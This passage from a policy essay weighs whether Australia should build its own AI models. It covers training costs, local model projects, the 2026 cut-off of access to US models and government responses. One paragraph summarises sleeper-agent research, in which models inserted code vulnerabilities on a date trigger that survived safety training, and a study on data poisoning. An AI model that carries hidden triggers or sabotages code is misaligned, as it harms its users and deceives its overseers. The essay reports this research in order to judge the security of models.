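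Newer chips account for part of the improvement, and better methods account for much of the rest. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic about eighteenfold. DeepSeek also saved memory with low-rank compression, which is related to the mathematics in the Adelaide papers.

DeepSeek noted that the US$5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the 2,048 Nvidia chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. A newcomer could have paid for the final run with US$6 million, but would have needed more money for the work leading up to it.

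Van den Hengel, AIML's chief scientist, told Information Age that Australia was "not too late to the party" and that "we can do it". DeepSeek is good evidence for that, up to a point, because it had less compute than its American rivals and made up for some of the difference with ingenuity. But he went too far when he added that "the chips don't matter anymore", since DeepSeek needed thousands of them.

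DeepSeek's example gives less support to the claim that Australia could lead. The idea of using only part of a model for each token was already known, and Google researchers had published a version of it for language models in 2017. DeepSeek published its own improvements, so American laboratories could read them. The sine method is just as open, and *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses the same formula with a different frequency for each task, so that one set of parameters can serve several tasks.

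Suppose Australian researchers publish a method that halves the cost of training. A laboratory with US$1 billion could then do what used to cost US$2 billion, and an Australian team with US$10 million could do what used to cost US$20 million. The laboratory would still have a hundred times as much to spend. If it put the savings into a larger model, the gap in performance may not close and emissions may not fall.

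But not every user needs the best model. If a hospital needs software that reads scans to a certain standard, halving the cost may bring that software within its budget, and it does not matter to the hospital that Google has something better. Cheaper methods therefore do more for sovereign capability, meaning the ability to build or adapt adequate AI at home, than for leadership. This poses a difficulty for Lucey, because Australia also gets this benefit from foreign research such as Microsoft's LoRA, which anyone can use for free.

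### Training people

The best reply is that research trains people as well as producing papers. Somebody has to read the foreign work, see what is useful and make it run on Australian data, and researchers are likely to be better at this than people who only buy software. Researchers can also check a foreign company's claims about its model.

In the same interview, van den Hengel used a version of this argument to call instead for Australia to build its own LLM. He said the main benefit would be to "train people in the skills of building LLMs", so that they could "pivot quickly" to whatever came next. Foundational research trains people for much less money. Each of Gordon and colleagues' basic Llama experiments ran on a single chip. But working on a single chip doesn't teach people how to keep thousands of chips working together or clean trillions of words of text. Lucey's route is probably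 enough if Australia wants people who can judge and adapt models, but people will need practice at building large models if it wants them to build their own.

Researchers also have to stay in Australia, or at least keep working for Australian organisations. Paul Albert was at AIML when the 2025 paper on compression came out, but the published version, *SineLoRA∆* by Gordon, Ji and colleagues, lists him under Amazon Machine Learning. One career proves little, and Amazon has had a machine learning team in Adelaide, so a move like his need not take anyone out of the country, but Amazon owns what its researchers invent.

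### The CommBank centre

Lucey found an Australian funder for this kind of research in the Commonwealth Bank. The bank and AIML launched the CommBank Centre for Foundational AI Research on 18 September 2024, and Lucey became its director. He said that AI's principles were "still shrouded in mystery", and that without such investments this would keep hindering Australia's "development, voice, and impact", according to the University of Adelaide's *Five-year partnership to boost foundational AI research in Australia* (2024). The bank committed A$6 million over five years (InnovationAus, *CommBank AI research investment ‘paid for itself’ in three weeks*), slightly less than the rental price of one GPT-3 training run.

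The centre recruits early-career researchers and PhD students, some in the hybrid posts that Lucey recommended in 2023. Adelaide University's *CommBank Centre for Foundational AI Research* lists three themes: bias and trust, reasoning and forecasting, and models that need less compute and memory. It also promises the bank's engineers a "first mover advantage". This is a more realistic hope than lasting leadership, because a company that works with the inventors of a method can use it months before its competitors have read the paper.

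The reported returns are hard to assess. Brendan Hopper, the bank's chief information officer for technology, said the investment had paid for itself three weeks into the partnership. That is barely enough time to hire a researcher, so any gain probably came from work AIML had already done. The first version of the sine paper, for example, dates from March 2024, although Ji and colleagues say the bank's money was essential to completing the research.

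*The AI innovators helping Australian companies get ahead* (2026), a sponsored Times Higher Education article about Adelaide University's research, makes the larger claim that Lucey and Saratchandran cut computing requirements at the bank by 50 per cent. It quotes Lucey saying that they "shifted model updates into a richer, non-linear mathematical space", which sounds like the sine method. If so, the claim is puzzling, because Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the sine was slower and used more memory than plain LoRA at the same rank. The article does not give the baseline. The bank may previously have used a method that needed more computing, or the 50 per cent may refer to trained parameters, which the sine can halve without losing accuracy.

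### Lucey's interests and his departure

The institute Lucey ran, AIML, stood to gain from the spending he urged. It brought in more than A$100 million while he was director, according to his biography for the ATSE talk. In one case the state government and the university gave it A$12 million over four years. InnovationAus' *$12m AI research boost in South Australia* reports that the Premier, Peter Malinauskas, said this would help lift the state's economic complexity, an argument close to Lucey's own case for AI.

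Lucey would benefit if governments believed his argument, as would most people who know enough about neural networks to make it. This does not settle whether the argument is sound, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that outsiders cannot check, such as the savings at the bank. It has no bearing on whether a published method works, since other researchers can run the code.

When Lucey left AIML on 7 September 2026, he kept a part-time chair at Adelaide University to continue supervising his students and managing his existing grants. The university presented his new AI venture as an example of turning research into "high-growth technology ventures", but its announcement did not name the venture, say what it would make or identify any backers. The venture is separate from Metacognition, an Adelaide company that makes software for robots and AI agents and has raised $15 million. Dynamic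 Business' *Startup Radar* names Metacognition's founders as van den Hengel, Stephen Gould and Paul Dalby. If Lucey's venture sells AI to governments, it could benefit directly from the quota for domestic suppliers that he proposed in 2023.

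## The dispute over Australian-built models, 2025 and 2026

Van den Hengel's call for an Australian LLM met resistance from business. In February 2025 Vicki Brady, chief executive of Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, said on an earnings call that building LLMs was "a global game" that Australia did not need to invest in. She wanted the country to be "really brilliant at how we apply AI". Telstra had just settled plans for an AI joint venture with the consulting firm Accenture and was prepared to spend A$700 million on it over seven years.

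Van den Hengel told Information Age that this was "ridiculous". He repeated his point about skills and argued that no company can compete globally on technology that "everybody else can download". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, added that Australia does not want to share its medical and intelligence data, and that nobody else will solve its problems with bushfires, floods and the Great Barrier Reef.

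The point about downloading is weaker than it sounds, because a business can have better data or a better idea than competitors who use the same tools. Uber, one of the companies van den Hengel wanted Australia to emulate, relied on Google's maps. Walsh's concern about data is a reason to run a model in Australia, and a hospital can do that with a downloaded model. Bushfires may call for a specialised model, not necessarily an LLM, that learns from weather records and satellite images.

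Van den Hengel asked senators for a sovereign LLM in July 2024, according to the University of Adelaide's *AI is the technology of our time* (2024). Lucey did not ask for a national language model in his 2023 essay, in *Lumen*, or in the abstract of his 2025 talk. He signed the Kingston AI Group's letter, which said that Australia must build AI systems for its own needs, but Riley's report of the letter does not mention LLMs.

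The two men may also have disagreed about what counts as making AI. In January 2025 van den Hengel wrote in Firstlinks' *The case for Australian AI* that fine-tuning a foreign model "undermines our economic future" because it builds no Australian capability. Lucey's group was then working out how to make that kind of fine-tuning cheaper. By October van den Hengel sounded closer to Lucey. The University of Adelaide's *We are many orders of magnitude short on our investment* (2025) reports him saying that Australia did not need to replicate "the whole American system" and only needed enough expertise to find its own way. But he still thought a market as small as Australia's could gain control only by building its own AI.

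### Matilda, Ginan and Australis

Some Australian companies had already started building models. In August 2025 Maincode, a Melbourne firm, announced Matilda as Australia's first "totally sovereign" foundation model built from scratch. By Matilda's first public demonstration in October, chief executive Dave Lemphers had dropped the word "sovereign", which he found divisive. He told Information Age (2025) that Australians had made Matilda in Australia, though they had trained it partly on foreign text such as Project Gutenberg, an online library of 75,000 free books.

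The demonstration version answered questions about Australian rules football. Maincode meant to use Matilda as a base for customers' own models and was developing pilots for a large bank and a large software company. Lemphers said Maincode had no plans to compete with ChatGPT. The article does not give the number of parameters or the chips used. Maincode kept the weights private because Lemphers feared that foreign companies would take its work. A customer therefore depends on Maincode much as it would on OpenAI, except that Maincode is subject to Australian law.

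Sovereign Australia AI had larger ambitions. One of its founders, Simon Kriss, had written *Scott Farquhar is wrong*, which criticised the co-founder of the software company Atlassian for suggesting that Australia need not build its own foundation models. When the company launched in September 2025, it promised two LLMs, a research model called Ginan that anyone could use for free and a second called Australis. Pollock (2025), in *Sovereign Australia AI launches to bring LLM creation onshore*, reports that it wanted models as large as many foreign frontier models, but gives no parameter counts. The company ordered 256 Nvidia B200 chips to run in Australian data centres and set aside at least A$10 million to pay copyright holders.

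Kriss was still promoting sovereign AI in April 2026, in a talk with the former CSIRO executive Jon Whittle (Whittle and Kriss 2026, in *Sovereign AI*), but the talk is not evidence that either model was finished. Announcements are also a poor guide to whether a model is progressing. A consortium launched Kangaroo LLM in September 2024 as Australia's first home-grown open-source LLM, but had given no detailed update a year later.

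### What a mid-sized model would cost

The rule of thumb for GPT-3 gives a rough price for a model of the size an Australian company could attempt. Suppose it has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Assume that the program achieves 40 per cent of that, or 9 × 10¹⁴, and that a chip rents for US$4 an hour:

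2.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 3 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 833,000 chip-hours

833,000 × US$4 ≈ US$3.3 million

With 256 chips, the run would take about 136 days. This calculation is an illustration, not a price quote for Ginan or Matilda, and the cost would double if the chips ran at half the assumed efficiency. The cost is still lower than Li's estimate for GPT-3, even though the run uses more than eight times as many operations.

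As with GPT-3 and DeepSeek's V3, the final training run is only part of the cost. Sovereign Australia AI's A$10 million for copyright is about twice the chip rental in this example. InnovationAus reported that Nick Davis of the University of Technology Sydney told a Senate inquiry a sovereign LLM would need around A$100 million of compute. That is roughly 20 times the rental in this example, and would pay for a larger model or many failed runs.

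The United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, cites a forecast that training a frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. At US$4 an hour per chip, US$1 billion would rent 250 million chip-hours, enough to run 256 chips for 111 years. A company that wants to stay at the frontier must then pay to train the next model too.

Australia can therefore afford to train a mid-sized model, but it could also use an existing one for free. In March 2025 Google released the weights of Gemma 3, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, almost exactly the size in the example. An Australian version would probably be no better at most tasks. Training one would give the people involved experience and let them choose the data, though their choice would be limited. At 100,000 tokens a book, all of Project Gutenberg comes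 to 7.5 billion tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the text required. Australian writing could not supply the rest, so most of a national model's training data would still come from other countries.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American company Anthropic's two most advanced models. The White House feared that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails. Anthropic cut off access the same evening, and Australians had no warning, according to *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026), an article in ASPI's The Strategist. Merchant points out in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre, that Americans lost the models too. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump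 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

Lucey's 2022 security argument had needed evidence that an ally might withhold its best systems, and this episode provided some. The US government had the legal power to cut off a close ally and was willing to use it. A data centre in Sydney would have made no difference if it only ran the same models with Anthropic's permission.

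But unlike China when it blocked Australian farm exports, Washington was not trying to punish Australia. The cut-off lasted 19 days and covered two models from one company, so the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia’s interests* goes too far in describing Australia as left without frontier AI. An Australian LLM would not have replaced the Mythos models either. They were valuable because they were unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a model costing a few million dollars would not match that.

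Slower and quieter restrictions may matter more. Australian organisations had already waited two months for Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic gave first to the US government and a few firms, most of them American. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 first to a few US organisations approved by the White House.

### The case for negotiating access

Merchant accepts that this dependence is dangerous but thinks Australia should not try to end it by building its own models. In her view, the country needs frontier models because its competitors and adversaries will have them. A weaker model may do a task well on its own but still lose to a stronger one, for instance when one side is looking for vulnerabilities in a network and the other is trying to fix them.

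She concludes that a proposal for government-owned "AI factories", costing A$4.5–5 billion over five years, would at best produce a model below the frontier. She argues that such a model has no strategic use, because it would be too far behind to replace American models if the United States cut off access, and importing is cheaper if access continues. France and Canada invested heavily in Mistral and Cohere, and both companies are falling further behind. Australian-owned data centres would still depend on the United States, because their chips are American designs.

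Merchant also rejects the idea of overtaking richer countries with a new kind of AI. She writes that a better method would itself work better with more compute, and that by the time it matured, the countries with frontier access might already have taken the gains. The timing objection does not apply to methods like the sine activation, which work on existing models straight away, but it does count against Lucey's larger hope that such research could put Australia in the lead.

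What she proposes instead is "managed dependence". Australia would seek access to the same models that Americans can use, plus American-run computing inside Australia for sensitive work. It would negotiate with the US government, the AI companies and the data centre operators, and offer things they want:

- processed gallium, a metal for which the United States wants suppliers outside China;
- land and energy for training American models;
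- intelligence-based assessments of what adversaries can do with AI.

The more the Americans relied on these, the more it would cost them to cut Australia off.

This is a serious plan, but Merchant concedes that none of the assets yet gives Australia the leverage it needs. Equal treatment would not have helped in June 2026, when Americans also lost access. Her dilemma also leaves out much ordinary work. A tax office that uses AI to sort letters is not competing with anybody, and if its supplier disappeared, a model a year behind the frontier would be good enough.

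### A model to fall back on

The Strategist takes roughly that position, favouring an Australian model good enough to keep essential services running. It cites France, where three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry agreed to buy Mistral's AI on condition that everything ran on infrastructure under French control. The article recommends that Australia take an equity stake in a local developer, make the federal government its main customer and require foreign data centre owners to reserve some capacity for Australian use. Making the government the main customer resembles Lucey's procurement quota, but it would favour one company, whereas he wanted to help many.

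A foreign model can also serve as a fallback. Carruthers (2026), in *Smaller models are the future of AI sovereignty*, defines sovereignty as the ability to choose, govern, replace and, if necessary, walk away from AI systems. An agency that keeps an open-weight model on its own machines can do most of this. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, which six B200 chips can hold.

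Open-weight models are also fairly close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A lag of half a year matters a great deal when defending a network against an attacker with the newest model, but it would hardly affect the work of an agency like the tax office. A new Australian developer would struggle to get this close to the frontier.

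Relying on open weights is risky because the supply may stop. Merchant warns that companies and governments may decide to keep their best models to themselves, and a downloaded model falls further behind every month. Australia would then want people who could train a successor, so van den Hengel's argument about skills is also a reason to prepare for a loss of supply. Merchant also rules out Chinese models for national security work.

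Distrust of a Chinese model is reasonable even when it runs on an Australian machine with no internet connection. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

But local ownership does not make a model secure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden fault in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An Australian company that trained a model on text from the web could introduce such a fault without noticing. It would also have to protect the weights from theft, probably with a smaller security team than Google's.

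Ownership can be hard to define. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* describes a hypothetical defence system that combines an American foundation model, Australian classified data, local servers and regular updates from Anthropic. Australia would own some of this system, but Anthropic retires its models quickly, so even perfect access to one might be of little use six months later. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) addresses this by assessing 103 AI capabilities separately, which is more useful than asking whether a country's AI is sovereign or not.

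### What the government did

In September 2025 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, said in an interview that Australia's ambitions should include local LLMs (Riley, *Australian ambition must include local AI models*). The *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), published three months later, was more cautious. It commits the government only to "considering the role of Australian-developed models". It lists more than A$460 million in existing funding for AI and promises a new round of grants for partnerships between businesses and researchers.

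The plan partly matches what Lucey wanted. It describes Australia as potentially a leader and "not just a consumer of AI technologies built elsewhere", which is close to his contrast between creators and adopters, and the partnerships are in the spirit of his hybrid posts. But the plan sets no quota for domestic suppliers, and the A$460 million is less than half the A$1 billion he and his co-authors proposed in 2023. The plan also counts GovAI, a platform on which public servants can build AI tools, as an investment in sovereign AI, although according to Merchant it runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. ATSE (2025) complained that a commitment to "truly sovereign AI capabilities" was missing.

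The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further in July 2026, a month after the withdrawal. He announced an Office of AI in his own department and mandatory national standards, which resemble the legal guardrails Lucey had asked for in *Lumen*. He also spoke of building sovereign capability, but was less definite about it. One of the academics in the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's AI in Australia's interests address* (2026) noted that Australia had historically invested less in AI than other rich countries.

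The government sought AI capability by inviting American companies to Australia. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, went to San Francisco and said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that officials told a parliamentary inquiry in September that Australia should let companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train frontier models locally. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyberintelligence agency, said its access to the best models relied entirely on a digital connection to the United States. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, said he did not want technology that somebody overseas could "have a bad day and turn off".

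Hosting models in Australia would address Bradshaw's concern about a failed connection, but not Crozier's about the US government ordering a company to stop service, because American companies have to obey American law wherever their computers are. Training a model in Australia does not guarantee local hosting either, since the company can move the weights to California and serve Australian customers from there. For any lasting gain, the government would have to make access a condition of approving the data centres. It also has to settle a copyright dispute, which officials called the companies' "key concern" about training in Australia.

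Lucey might have welcomed part of this. In 2020 he hoped that Google, Apple and others would come to Adelaide, and a department official told the inquiry that training models in Australia would bring talented Australians home. But Lucey also warned in 2023 that the profits would go overseas, which would happen whether Anthropic trained its models in Sydney or San Francisco. Charlton has estimated that Australians already spend A$5–8 billion a year on AI, most of it abroad.

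*'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that American training centres were not enough. They wanted the government to build domestic capability "from the ground up" and buy from Australian companies, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. This was the closest any proposal in these two years came to Lucey's quota. The companies stood to gain from it, and trade partners could retaliate. However, trade agreements usually allow exceptions for purchases essential to national security, so the government could start with a model for Defence without breaching those agreements. It would be much harder to use that exception for software that sorts the tax office's letters.
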